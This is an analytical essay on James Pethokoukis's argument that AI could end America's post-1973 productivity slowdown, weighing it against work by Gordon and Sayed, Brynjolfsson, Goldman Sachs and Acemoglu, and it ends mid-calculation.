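# James Pethokoukis on AI, Productivity and Economic Growth

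## What growth problem does Pethokoukis think AI could solve?

James Pethokoukis is an American economic policy writer and a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right think tank in Washington, where he edits the AEIdeas blog. He also writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!* and wrote *The Conservative Futurist* (2023). His publisher, Hachette Book Group, calls him a policy analyst in *James Pethokoukis*. He studied at Northwestern University's journalism school, and before AEI he was the Washington columnist for Reuters Breakingviews and the business editor of *U.S. News & World Report*. He interprets economists' research for general readers and argues from it rather than building growth models himself, so his case depends on which studies he chooses and how well he reads them.

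American output per hour has grown slowly for most of the time since 1973. Pethokoukis thinks artificial intelligence could end this slow growth, though only after a delay.

### Levels, rates and percentage points

Labour productivity is economic output per hour worked, so economic growth is roughly growth in productivity plus growth in hours. In *A New Interpretation of Productivity Growth Dynamics* (2022), the economists Robert Gordon of Northwestern and Hassan Sayed of Princeton cite a January 2020 forecast by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for Congress. The CBO expected output to grow by 1.8 percent a year over the next decade, with 1.4 points coming from productivity and only 0.4 from extra hours. With baby boomers retiring and birth rates falling, extra hours cannot add much to growth.

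Output per hour can rise because each worker has more to work with: more equipment, more buildings, more software. Economists call this capital deepening. It can also rise because firms get more out of the same workers and the same equipment, through better technology or better organisation. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the measure of that, and economists calculate it as a leftover:

growth in output per hour = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

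Capital's share is about a third in a typical calculation, so 3 percent more capital per hour adds about one percentage point to labour productivity. Fuller versions of the formula add a term for workers' skills. TFP is whatever remains, so it includes measurement errors as well as the effects of inventions.

Much of the argument over AI is about whether it will bring a one-time gain or a lasting change in the growth rate. If a new tool eventually makes output per hour 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and firms take ten years to adopt it, growth runs about one percentage point faster for those ten years and then drops back. The economy keeps the 10 percent gain, but the gain stops growing. If growth instead rises permanently from 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year, the economy is also about 10 percent ahead after ten years, so a decade of strong growth is not enough to distinguish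 the two cases. With the permanent increase, however, the economy is 34 percent ahead after thirty years and 63 percent ahead after fifty.

Percent and percentage points are also easy to confuse. When growth goes from 1.5 to 3 percent a year, it rises by 1.5 percentage points, or 100 percent. A 10 percent increase would take it from 1.5 percent to only 1.65 percent.

Small differences in productivity growth matter because they compound. At 1.5 percent a year, output per hour doubles in about 47 years, roughly a working lifetime. At 3 percent, it quadruples in about the same time.

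### The slowdown after 1973

In *(Un)Happy 50th Anniversary of the Great Stagnation! But There's Hope!* (2023), Pethokoukis starts with the quarter century after the Second World War, when US real GDP grew by almost 4 percent a year and labour productivity by almost 3. Growth slowed in 1973. A recession began that November and lasted until March 1975, productivity fell for five quarters in a row, and productivity growth averaged just 1.1 percent a year through 1981. A boom from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s interrupted the slowdown, but growth then weakened again. The period is usually called the Great Stagnation, after a 2011 book by the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen.

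Pethokoukis singles out weak TFP growth, and the figures Gordon and Sayed compiled support him. These figures cover the business sector, which excludes government and nonprofit organisations.

| Period | Labour productivity growth (% a year) | TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1972 | 3.23 | 2.21 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| 1996–2004 | 3.31 | 1.81 |
| 2005–2009 | 2.04 | 0.09 |
| 2010–2016 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
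| 2017–2019 | 1.47 | 0.76 |

Between the first two periods, labour productivity growth fell by 1.71 percentage points and TFP growth fell by 1.69, so slower TFP growth accounted for nearly all of the original slowdown. American firms kept adding equipment and skills at about the same pace but gained much less from new technology and better methods, which is why a new technology looks like a plausible solution.

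To show what the slowdown cost, Pethokoukis borrows a thought experiment from Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. If productivity had kept growing after 1973 at the pace of the previous 25 years, incomes would have been 58 percent higher in 2013. The median household would have had another $30,000 a year, provided that households at every income level shared proportionally in the gain.

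In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, Furman assumed that each extra percent of productivity would add a percent to household income, and he ignored knock-on effects. Compounding the column's rounded growth rates gives a gap closer to 48 percent, so the 58 percent figure is better read as a rough indication of the loss than as an exact one. Furman also estimated that the typical household would have had 18 percent more income if inequality had not widened, and that the average household would have had 6 percent more if women's participation in paid work had kept rising. Productivity has by far the largest effect of the three, which is consistent with Pethokoukis's priorities.

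But faster productivity growth only makes higher pay possible; it doesn't determine who gets it. According to the same column, productivity grew by a healthy 2.3 percent a year from 1995 to 2013, while the average income of the bottom 90 percent of households fell by 0.2 percent a year. The CBO's broader measure of median income rose, but by only 0.4 percent a year.

Pethokoukis has reservations about the word "stagnation". In *Lost Future*, a 2021 issue of his newsletter *Faster, Please!*, he pointed to estimates by his AEI colleague Michael Strain that the typical worker's real wage had risen by a fifth or a third since 1990, depending on the inflation measure. He prefers to ask how America did against what was possible, and sometimes calls the slowdown the "Great Downshift". In the same issue, he cited an estimate by the economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers that median pay would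 have been about 41 percent higher in 2016 if productivity had kept growing at its pre-1973 pace. That gap is still very large, though smaller than Furman's figure, which is for a different measure and year.

Pethokoukis lists possible causes of the slowdown without choosing among them. Some concern technology. The economy may have finished exploiting the great inventions of the second Industrial Revolution, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, while computers proved important but less so, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Others concern policy and culture: too much regulation and aversion to risk, and too little adventurous research and business dynamism. He also lists the 1970s oil shock. He cites the CBO, which found no consensus among researchers in 2013, and the economic historian Brad DeLong, who wrote in 2022 that the slowdown "remains a mystery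 even today".

How much AI could help depends on the cause of slow growth, which remains unsettled. If good ideas have become harder to find, a technology that helps find them would address the problem directly. If the trouble is permits and caution, AI could run into the same obstacles as everything else. Pethokoukis takes both possibilities seriously, so he always pairs his case for AI with a case for deregulation and research spending.

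### Was the boom the exception?

Gordon and Sayed wrote their paper to explain why business-sector productivity jumped by 4.1 percent in the four quarters of 2020 after growing by only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s. Some observers credited automation, AI and home-office equipment.

Their answer starts from the fact that productivity is output per hour. If a firm's output falls by 5 percent and it cuts hours by 8 percent, its productivity rises, even though nobody has become better at their work. Gordon and Sayed argue that firms panicked in 2008–09 and laid off far more people than the fall in output called for. Productivity grew by 3.2 percent a year in those two years, but they estimate that it would have fallen by 0.8 percent a year without the excess layoffs. Rehiring then reversed the effect and held growth down to 0.9 percent a year from 2010 to 2016, when it would otherwise have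 been about 1.7 percent. The same pattern occurred more quickly in the pandemic. Productivity grew by 4.1 percent in 2020, then at an annual rate of 0.6 percent over the next five quarters.

Gordon and Sayed tested the idea by fitting their equations to data from 2007–19 and then using them to predict productivity growth during the pandemic. Predicted growth averaged 2.06 percent a year over the nine quarters to early 2022, against an actual 2.11 percent. The match is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on how long they assume the rehiring lasts. They chose eight quarters, which implies an underlying trend of 0.9 percent a year. Four quarters would imply 1.5 percent and twelve only 0.4 percent, and none of the three trends amounts to a revival.

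But productivity growth differed by industry. Over the nine quarters, productivity rose 3.3 percent a year in services whose staff could work from home and 0.4 percent a year in goods production, but fell 2.6 percent a year in services that need personal contact, such as restaurants and transport. The anniversary essay mentions only this half of the explanation. Pethokoukis had covered the other half, the layoffs, a few months earlier in AEI's *Hello, I Must Be Going*.

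With these distortions averaged out, business productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 2005 to 2019, close to the 1.5 percent rate from 1973 to 1995. Gordon and Sayed call the dot-com years, when it grew by 3.3 percent a year, a "historic outlier". They put the long-run rate for the whole economy, including government, at only about 1.1 percent.

Growth was slow in 38 of the 47 years from 1973 to 2019 and fast in only nine, so anyone who forecasts a revival cannot call it a return to normal. Economists usually credit the nine fast years, the dot-com boom, to personal computers, the internet and search engines. That boom looks more like a large one-time gain than a permanently higher growth rate. Someone who expects more from AI has to explain why its effect would be larger or last longer than that of all three technologies combined.

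For years it was unclear how long the boom had lasted. In his column, Furman treated all of 1995 to 2013 as an age of "productivity recovery", but warned that it would take many more years of data to tell whether that was a single era. The data available by 2022 supported the gloomier view that it was not.

Whether "outlier" is the right word depends on the period measured, though. Productivity grew by 3.2 percent a year for more than two decades before 1973. In *Lost Future*, Pethokoukis quoted CBO estimates that total factor productivity grew by nearly 2 percent a year in the 1920s and around 3 percent in the 1930s. Fast growth has come in waves over the past century, and the dispute is over whether another is coming.

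Pethokoukis accepted the finding and wrote in the anniversary essay that the stagnation continues. He argued that good policy towards scientists, technologists and entrepreneurs could still speed up growth, and ended with a study of how AI might make researchers more productive. This is a rather thin answer to Gordon and Sayed, because it gives a reason to hope for a break in the trend but no evidence that one had begun. Later data did not quickly provide that evidence either. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity During and Since the Pandemic* (2024) found that output per hour in mid-2024 was only just above its slow pre-pandemic path, although growth had been faster since the end of 2022, as Conversable Economist's *The Weird and Lovely Surge of US Productivity Growth* (2025) records.

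### A new Roaring '20s

Pethokoukis was forecasting a revival in growth well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two years earlier, the week Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced a program that could predict how proteins fold, he wrote a column for *The Week* titled *Is the great stagnation over?* In it he called himself "cautiously hopeful" about a "Roaring Twenties Redux," a long boom after the pandemic like the one that followed the influenza of 1918. He admitted that most economists instead expected a rebound and then a return to growth of about 2 percent. AI was already central to the column, chiefly as a research tool.

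In April 2021 he moderated an AEI panel on the same question, with Cowen, Strain, Catherine Tucker of MIT and Dietrich Vollrath of the University of Houston. Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?* (2021) reported a general consensus that the stagnation was nearing its end. Strain was the most confident, because he thought firms had every motive to find profitable uses for better batteries, vaccines and AI. Cowen, who had thought in 2011 that the stagnation would end within twenty years, said that "odds are what we're seeing today is the great stagnation ending".

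Cowen heavily qualified the optimism in *Tyler Cowen on the end of the Great Stagnation*, an exchange that Pethokoukis published. He said many of the coming innovations might hardly register in GDP. A malaria vaccine would save a great many lives but add little to American output per head. Solar panels would mainly prevent a disaster, and people do not feel richer when a disaster is avoided. Pethokoukis objected that an acceleration would surely show up in some statistic, and Cowen replied that it would show up in public health statistics. That is a good answer about human welfare, but it leaves a forecast of faster productivity growth without support and makes it harder to say what evidence would count against the optimists.

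He also asked the panel to imagine that the stagnation had continued for another ten years and to explain what had gone wrong. Strain worried about policies that stop new technologies from emerging, and Vollrath worried about a culture of excessive caution. Cowen guessed that the country would have met its emergencies well and then "sunk back into our sloth". Nobody's first answer was that the technologies would turn out to be weak, the possibility that Gordon's work raises most directly.

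Pethokoukis discussed AI as one of several promising technologies. When he introduced the podcast version of the panel, *Is the Great Stagnation Over?*, he listed it with gene editing, blockchain and clean energy. *Lost Future* says the next big wave might be AI, robotics, advanced nuclear power and genetic engineering. Remote work and the rapid development of the Covid vaccines also made him more hopeful.

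By spring 2022, Pethokoukis was calling the idea his "New Roaring '20s Thesis." AEI's *Productivity growth* page lists his articles *Is AI Finally Ready to Supercharge the US Economy?*, from March, and *5 Reasons Why I Still Believe In My New Roaring '20s Thesis*, from April. By then the pandemic productivity surge was disappearing from the data, and in July he published *The Pandemic-Era Productivity Boom That Wasn't*. ChatGPT came out four months later, and within a week he was writing about its effect on jobs.

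So his optimism did not start with chatbots. Less flatteringly, he kept his thesis after it lost its first statistical support in 2022, relying increasingly on AI to justify it instead of vaccines, remote work and the post-pandemic rebound. In February 2024, after three quarters of strong productivity growth, he returned to the idea of the New Roaring '20s and asked in *Faster, Please!*'s *Two takes on America's emerging (maybe) productivity boom* whether a "Great Upshift" had started.

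## Why does he expect AI to raise growth, and why only after a delay?

Pethokoukis expects AI to raise growth because he sees it as a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy as steam power and electricity were. He argues that such technologies raise productivity only after firms have reorganised around them, so an optimist should expect weak productivity figures in the early years. He also argues that AI could speed up research itself, though his forecast is conditional on government policy.

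About 500 days after ChatGPT came out, Pethokoukis (2024), in *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam or Just Heating Up?*, thought it was too early to know whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were a major productivity technology, and equally early to write them off. In a later essay for the online magazine The Dispatch, *AI: An Engine of Human Progress*, he called AI "the next digital general-purpose technology" and grouped it with electricity, the internal combustion engine and the internet.

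*Generative AI at the crossroads*, a 2025 Brookings Institution working paper by the economists Martin Neil Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto, sets three criteria for that label. People must adopt the technology widely. It must lead to many further innovations, including new products, better processes and new ways of organising a business. It must also keep improving, which leads to another round of innovation.

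### The electric factory

Pethokoukis relies on the Stanford economist Paul David to explain the delay. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied in 1990 that electricity had once looked just as disappointing.

Pethokoukis (2023) recounts the slow spread of electricity in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Inventors produced the light bulb in 1879, but at the turn of the century only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took until the 1920s to reach half, and electricity did not affect productivity growth until then.

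Factory owners had good reason to wait, because their existing steam- and water-powered plants still worked and replacing them was not profitable. Those who did switch at first only replaced the steam engine with electric power and kept the old central system for driving the machines. The large gains came in the 1920s, when factories began to give each machine its own motor. This "unit drive" saved energy and let owners build lighter, single-storey factories with new layouts. Architects and engineers had to work out the details industry by industry.

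David's argument looked prescient when the computer boom arrived in the 1990s. But electricity and computers both eventually raised productivity, and successful cases alone cannot show how often a slow start leads to a boom.

AI has also spread faster than electricity did. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gallup survey in which half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. Electricity did little for productivity in 1900 partly because hardly anyone had it. That explanation fits AI much less well, so any delay has to come mainly from shallow use and from firms that have not yet changed how they work. There is some evidence of both. Only 13 percent of the workers in the Gallup survey used AI daily, and a Census Bureau survey in March 2026 found that about 17 percent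 of firms used it at all.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation takes time and can make productivity look worse while under way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) use this to help explain why AI was advancing quickly while productivity growth was slow. They call the pattern a J-curve, an analogy Lawrence Summers suggested to them.

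Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. It buys an AI system and moves five employees off production to redesign procedures and train their colleagues. Output falls to 95 units while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The five have built something valuable, but official statistics count very little of such in-house work as investment. In the second year they carry on, and output stays at 95. In the third year they go back to production, the new procedures make everyone 10 percent more productive than at the start, and output reaches 110. Measured productivity rises by 16 percent that year.

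The statistics understate the company's progress at first and overstate it later. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly forming a J. Pethokoukis summarized the idea in his essay on David, writing that a new technology can seem to hurt productivity growth at first because the investment in it is not yet raising output.

The J-curve can explain a slow start, but it could explain decades of slow growth only if firms kept diverting more and more of their effort. In the company's second year, productivity was low but had stopped falling, because the company was diverting no more effort than the year before. Likewise, unmeasured investment holds down growth only while it is increasing relative to the rest of the economy.

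Brynjolfsson and colleagues were also writing about an earlier wave of AI, mainly systems that recognise images and speech. They first presented the work in 2017, during the slow growth that followed the dot-com boom, so optimists were already using the delay to explain weak figures five years before ChatGPT. The argument may still be right, but it doesn't specify a date by which growth should have risen.

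### The Danish study

In May 2025 Pethokoukis applied this reasoning to new disappointing results. Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen had tracked 25,000 workers across Denmark in late 2023 and early 2024. Many workers had eagerly taken up chatbots, and firms were introducing their own, but Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on wages, hours or employment. They compared their results to Solow's remark about computers.

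Pethokoukis (2025) wrote in *Productivity paradox* that the finding "should encourage rather than alarm technology optimists". He argued that rapid adoption with little economic effect was exactly what economists would expect from a general-purpose technology in its early years.

He is right that the study does not refute him, but it does not support him either, because a technology that never brought economic gains would produce the same early figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed this possibility, which they called "false hopes", first among their candidate explanations. They noted that nuclear power never became too cheap to meter and that fusion had been twenty years away for sixty years. They concluded that it was too soon to dismiss optimism about AI, which is more modest than taking encouragement from a null result.

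The study also tests productivity only indirectly. If a chatbot helps an accountant finish more work in the same hours for the same salary, output per hour rises but pay, hours and employment don't change. The Danish results do count against the claim that chatbots were already transforming the labour market by early 2024.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

What counts as better evidence depends on what kind of technology AI is. Baily and his co-authors distinguish three kinds. A technology like the light bulb brings a one-time gain, which stops growing once everyone has it. One like the dynamo, their example of a general-purpose technology, keeps growth up for longer because it leads to other inventions and reorganisations. One like the microscope improves research, so it can raise growth by making discoveries cheaper.

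If AI is a light bulb, productivity growth should fade as adoption levels off. If it is a dynamo, firms that have reorganised around it should pull ahead of firms that only bought it, and the gains should continue after most firms have adopted it. If it is a microscope, researchers should produce more useful discoveries for the same money. If it is a failure, which is the one case the early figures cannot exclude, firms will adopt it, finish reorganising and still see no gain in productivity.

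Baily and colleagues think generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has the features of both a dynamo and a microscope. It has led to further innovations, including agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to which programmers can hand over whole tasks. It is also getting cheaper to build, as the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. This is good evidence that AI meets the criteria for a general-purpose technology, but weaker evidence about productivity. Their reasons for caution include that firms that were digital from the start adapt easily while others may not, and that computing took about fifty years to go from the transistor to a productivity surge.

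They also raise a more awkward point for Pethokoukis, which is that earlier digital technologies, including older forms of machine learning, already contribute to today's growth rate, and their contribution may be fading. Generative AI would then have to replace what is lost just to keep growth at its current rate, so it could contribute a lot without ending the Great Stagnation.

The computer boom of the 1990s suggests that productivity gains from AI will appear first among technology producers. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Why the AI Dividend Isn't Here Yet*, reported an analysis by JPMorgan strategists, who found that these producers had led the rest of the economy by several years. Productivity in the computer and electronics industry grew by 21 percent a year in the five years to 1999. In mid-2025 the strategists found only "quite modest" productivity growth in AI-heavy industries such as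 software. They also could not yet see an investment boom like that of the 1990s, when private nonresidential investment rose from 11.2 to 14.7 percent of GDP.

This test is more demanding than the Danish one because its result could contradict the delay argument. If AI follows the pattern of the 1990s, software companies should show large gains well before hospitals and restaurants do. Pethokoukis called the analysis "downbeat" but shared it one day after publishing a post arguing that AI could be a productivity dynamo.

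### Faster research

In his Dispatch essay, Pethokoukis estimated that AI could plausibly add 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to economic growth if businesses adopt it broadly and invest in the skills and business models to go with it. He found it "even more tantalizing" that AI might speed up innovation itself and help produce new drugs, materials and sources of energy.

The estimate he used for this in January 2023 came from Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson of MIT's FutureTech group. They studied deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and found that research using it depends more on capital, such as computers, than other research does. It is therefore worth giving each scientist more capital, which makes them more productive.

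A stripped-down growth model shows why this could matter so much. Suppose that 1 percent more research capital speeds up technological growth by *b* percent, and 1 percent more scientists speeds it up by *s* percent. Ideas also get harder to find, so each 1 percent advance in technology slows further growth by *d* percent. If research capital grows in line with the economy, and the number of scientists in line with the population, technology settles at a steady rate:

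growth in technology = growth in the number of scientists × (*b* + *s*) ÷ (*d* − *b*)

If the number of scientists grows by 1 percent a year and *d* is 1, technology grows by 1.25 percent a year when *b* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.8. If research comes to depend more on capital, so that *b* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.4, technology grows by 2.5 percent a year. These numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is general. Better technology makes the economy larger, and a larger economy can afford more research equipment, which improves technology again.

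Pethokoukis reported that Besiroglu and his co-authors, using their own estimates, calculated that productivity growth would rise to between 2.1 and 2.4 percent a year. That is 1.7 to 2 times the 1.2 percent average from 1948 to 2021, and 2.6 to 3 times the 0.8 percent since 2000. These rates must refer to total factor productivity, since output per hour grew considerably faster than 1.2 percent over the longer period.

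The calculation rests on a large assumption, that deep learning would let other fields use capital as effectively as computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Researchers in computer vision can run most of their experiments on computers, but a drug company that uses AI to choose a molecule still has to wait for patients to respond to it. The doubling is better read as an estimate of what would happen if most research came to resemble computer vision, not as a forecast.

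Economists are far from agreeing on how much a faster pace of research could add to growth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl cite the economist Charles Jones, who has considered, as a thought experiment, growth of perhaps 10 percent a year if computers come to replace people in innovation.

In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to provide direct laboratory evidence of AI's effect on research. It described how a large American company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. The output of the best scientists reportedly nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained little.

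The paper first appeared online in November 2024. According to AEI, Pethokoukis published a post called *An Encouraging Study on the Transformative Potential of AI* on November 12. The date and title suggest that he was probably praising this paper, but that is not certain. In May 2025, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) disowned the paper, which was written by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, by then a former doctoral student there. The university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Its results are therefore worthless as evidence for AI-assisted research. It is unclear whether Pethokoukis published a correction.

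He continued to make the argument without it. In *Why AI Could Be a Productivity Dynamo*, Pethokoukis (2025) described three ways AI could make invention cheaper: it can generate enormous numbers of designs, replace some costly experiments with simulations, and summarise scientific literature. His AEI colleague Will Rinehart (2026) took up the dynamo and microscope comparison in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, and said the conclusion depends on whether the early results are correct.

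Much of the broad evidence shows how often researchers use AI more than what they discover with it. Baily and colleagues found that about 60 public companies a quarter had mentioned AI in connection with research since 2023. They also point to a roughly 50 percent rise in AI-related patents, but patenting had already reached that level in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

### What government has to get right

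Pethokoukis (2024), in *My chat (+transcript) with Google economist Guy Ben-Ishai*, wrote that the gains from AI depend on whether generative AI is a general-purpose technology, how smoothly workers change jobs, how employers set their priorities, and whether America chooses to lead in using AI.

Regulation is Pethokoukis's most persistent worry. In *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, he endorsed an argument by Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University. In the 1990s American regulators admitted that they could not foresee how people would use the internet and mostly left it alone, but they are stepping in early with generative AI. Goldman expects compliance costs to drive out smaller companies, leaving a few giants whose power leads to more regulation. Pethokoukis cited as a parallel the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, whose reviews have delayed dams,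 pipelines and power lines for half a century. The comparison with the internet assumes that AI's risks are of a similar kind, and Pethokoukis does little in that essay to defend this assumption.

By late 2025 he was more worried about trade. In *How bad policy can offset the AI boom* (Faster, Please!, 2025), he wrote that America was accelerating on AI while raising tariffs by an average of 15 percent. Citing research from the San Francisco Fed, he argued that large tariff increases work like a broad tax increase, reducing investment and demand just when companies need cheap inputs and the confidence to spend. Despite the money going into AI, total real business investment had risen by only 4 percent in a year. He noted that the 1990s boom had coincided with falling trade barriers and stable fiscal policy. He recommended "economic openness, regulatory humility, public investment, fiscal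 prudence".

Pethokoukis took his main evidence from JPMorgan, which reported that productivity growth had slipped back to its pre-pandemic trend of 1.5 percent. He concluded that trade wars and uncertainty were "perfectly" offsetting the momentum from AI. But growth would also be on trend if neither AI nor tariffs had affected it, so his claim needs a separate estimate of each effect. JPMorgan drew a parallel with Brexit, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated had reduced British productivity growth by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year. They made that estimate by comparing Britain with other countries. A similar comparison between America and countries that adopted AI without raising tariffs could show whether AI was producing a boom that bad policy offset.

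## How does he use Goldman Sachs's forecast, and how does he answer Daron Acemoglu?

Pethokoukis often takes his numbers from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Its economists expect generative AI to raise American productivity by about 15 percent eventually but to add almost nothing before 2027, which fits his argument for a delay. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, expects a gain of less than 1 percent over ten years. Pethokoukis published three responses to him in 2024, one of them about Goldman's reply to Acemoglu. The two estimates differ mainly because Acemoglu counts only the work that firms will find worth automating within ten years, while Goldman counts all the work it expects AI to take over eventually.

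### How Goldman built its forecast

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They started from O*NET, a database that describes more than 900 American occupations in terms of 39 work activities and grades the difficulty of each activity from 1 to 7. They judged that AI could do 13 of these activities up to difficulty 4. For example, it could work out the interest cost of financing a new building, but not analyse the cost of medical care at every American hospital, which has a difficulty of 6. They also assumed that AI could not automate jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of all American work. The share ranged from 46 percent in office administration to 1 percent in the cleaning and maintenance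 of buildings and grounds.

They then estimated that AI could do at least half the tasks in about 7 percent of jobs, and assumed that employers would replace these workers. Most would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. If AI does the former work of seven employees in every hundred, and those seven produce almost as much elsewhere, total output rises by nearly 7 percent with the same number of people. If the seven stayed unemployed, output per hour would still rise, but total output would not.

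The rest of the gain comes from people who keep their jobs and use AI for part of their work. To estimate it, the economists used five studies of firms that had adopted AI, which mostly found that output per worker grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster afterwards. All five came out in or before the year ChatGPT was released, so they cover older kinds of AI, and the economists acknowledged that this made extrapolation hard.

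Goldman Sachs forecasts that generative AI will raise labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, starting only when about half of businesses have adopted it. Goldman chose that threshold because the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer both started at around that level of adoption, some twenty years after each was invented. Those booms also added about 1.5 points a year.

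A boost of that size would double the recent growth rate of 1.5 percent and bring it close to the pace before 1973. But it is a one-time gain of roughly 15 percent over a decade, after which growth would drop back. The boost falls to 0.3 points if AI can do little more than skim a short article for its main point, and rises to 2.9 if it can manage the hospital analysis. Spreading adoption over twenty years halves the boost. The economists thought these estimates too uncertain to include in the bank's official forecasts at the time.

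The same report contains the widely quoted claim that AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion. That figure is hard to reconcile with its estimate that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 1.4 percentage points across the countries Goldman covers, which would add up to about 15 percent over ten years. The report doesn't explain the difference.

### Why 1.5 points became 0.4

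Goldman first put AI into its official growth forecasts in autumn 2023, adding 0.4 percentage points to annual US growth by 2034 and an average of 0.3 points in other developed economies. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives both the 0.4-point figure and the 1.5-point one. They measure different things, so the smaller figure isn't a downgrade. The 1.5 points are AI's full contribution in the ten years after widespread adoption begins. The 0.4 points are how much Goldman raised a forecast that already included a good deal of new technology.

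Investment in computing and communications had been the main source of productivity growth in rich countries for two or three decades, so adding all of AI's contribution on top of that trend would count some progress twice. Goldman also expected productivity growth from other sources to slow and some AI spending to replace other investment. If AI adds one percentage point to growth while everything else adds 0.6 points less, growth rises by only 0.4 points.

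Goldman's economists put AI's own contribution at 6.1 percent of GDP by 2034. But if the extra growth rises steadily from zero in 2026 to 0.4 points in 2034, output ends up only about 2 percent higher than under the old forecast. By that rough calculation, about two-thirds of AI's contribution would make up for growth lost elsewhere, the problem Baily and his co-authors raised about older digital technologies. An extra 0.4 points would also raise productivity growth from 1.5 percent to about 1.9, far below the 3.2 percent America had before 1973.

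In The Dispatch, Pethokoukis estimates that AI could plausibly add 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to growth, which is close to Goldman's smaller number. He is more cautious than he seems when he cites the bank's larger one.

Goldman has since changed its total very little. According to AEI's *Don’t Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), Pethokoukis reported in January 2026 that the bank's economists still thought AI could eventually automate about a quarter of American work hours. In a July podcast from the bank, summarized in Market Signal's *Goldman Sachs Exchanges* (2026), Joseph Briggs again forecast a 15 percent gain at full adoption. He now expected AI to displace about 9 percent of workers, or 15 million people, over a ten-year transition, up from 7 percent in the 2023 report, but he thought new jobs would absorb them all.

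### The reply to Christopher Mims

In 2024 Christopher Mims, a technology columnist at the *Wall Street Journal*, argued that the AI revolution was already slowing down. He said developers had used up most of the available internet text, competing models were becoming hard to tell apart, chips cost more than AI earned, and workers were slow to change their habits. Pethokoukis replied in June that anyone making an investment case for AI should consider these points carefully. He then used a recent Goldman report, *The AI Transition One Year Later*, to look at adoption.

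Goldman had found that under 5 percent of American firms used generative AI, "well below" the level that would produce large gains across the economy. Only 12 percent of the technology chiefs it surveyed planned to spend at least 5 percent of their budgets on generative AI in the next year, but half expected to within three years. Its economists remained confident that AI would "eventually provide a meaningful boost to economic growth", because investment was rising quickly and early adopters reported significant gains. They expected no more than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth in the US until 2027, and most of the global gain after 2030.

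Pethokoukis was fair to Mims in quoting the low adoption figure as well as the confidence. But the confidence is a judgement about the next decade, not a measurement like the adoption figure. No data available in 2024 could have contradicted a forecast of almost no effect before 2027. His reply is a good argument that Mims had given up too early, but it gives less reason to think that AI will succeed.

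He gave Klarna, a Swedish payments company, as an example of what success would look like. Klarna said generative AI had helped it cut sales and marketing spending by 11 percent in a quarter and had saved it $1.5 million on making images. Savings like these raise productivity only if sales hold up and the people who used to do the work find other useful work.

Goldman was also divided. Three weeks after the reply, the bank published *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg 2024), a debate about AI spending. In it, Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve to justify its cost. He doubted that the cost would ever fall enough to automate a large share of work. He also expected competition to wipe out any advantage for companies that used AI. That would hurt their shareholders, but productivity would still rise and customers would benefit from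 lower prices. His point about cost is more damaging to the optimists' case, and it is also central to Acemoglu's estimate.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, used a result called Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten. When one activity becomes slightly cheaper, total factor productivity rises by the activity's share of the economy times the saving. If handling insurance claims accounts for 2 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 percent, because that fraction of the economy's resources is now free for other uses. For AI, this gives:

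TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu took both inputs from other people's research. One study found that AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value. A second study, on computer vision, found that firms could profitably automate only 23 percent of the tasks within its reach in the next ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. For the saving, he averaged two experiments in which AI had reduced labour costs by 27 percent. Labour is only part of what a task costs, and his results imply that it makes up a little over half. The saving on the whole cost is then about 15 percent:

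4.6% × 15% ≈ 0.7%

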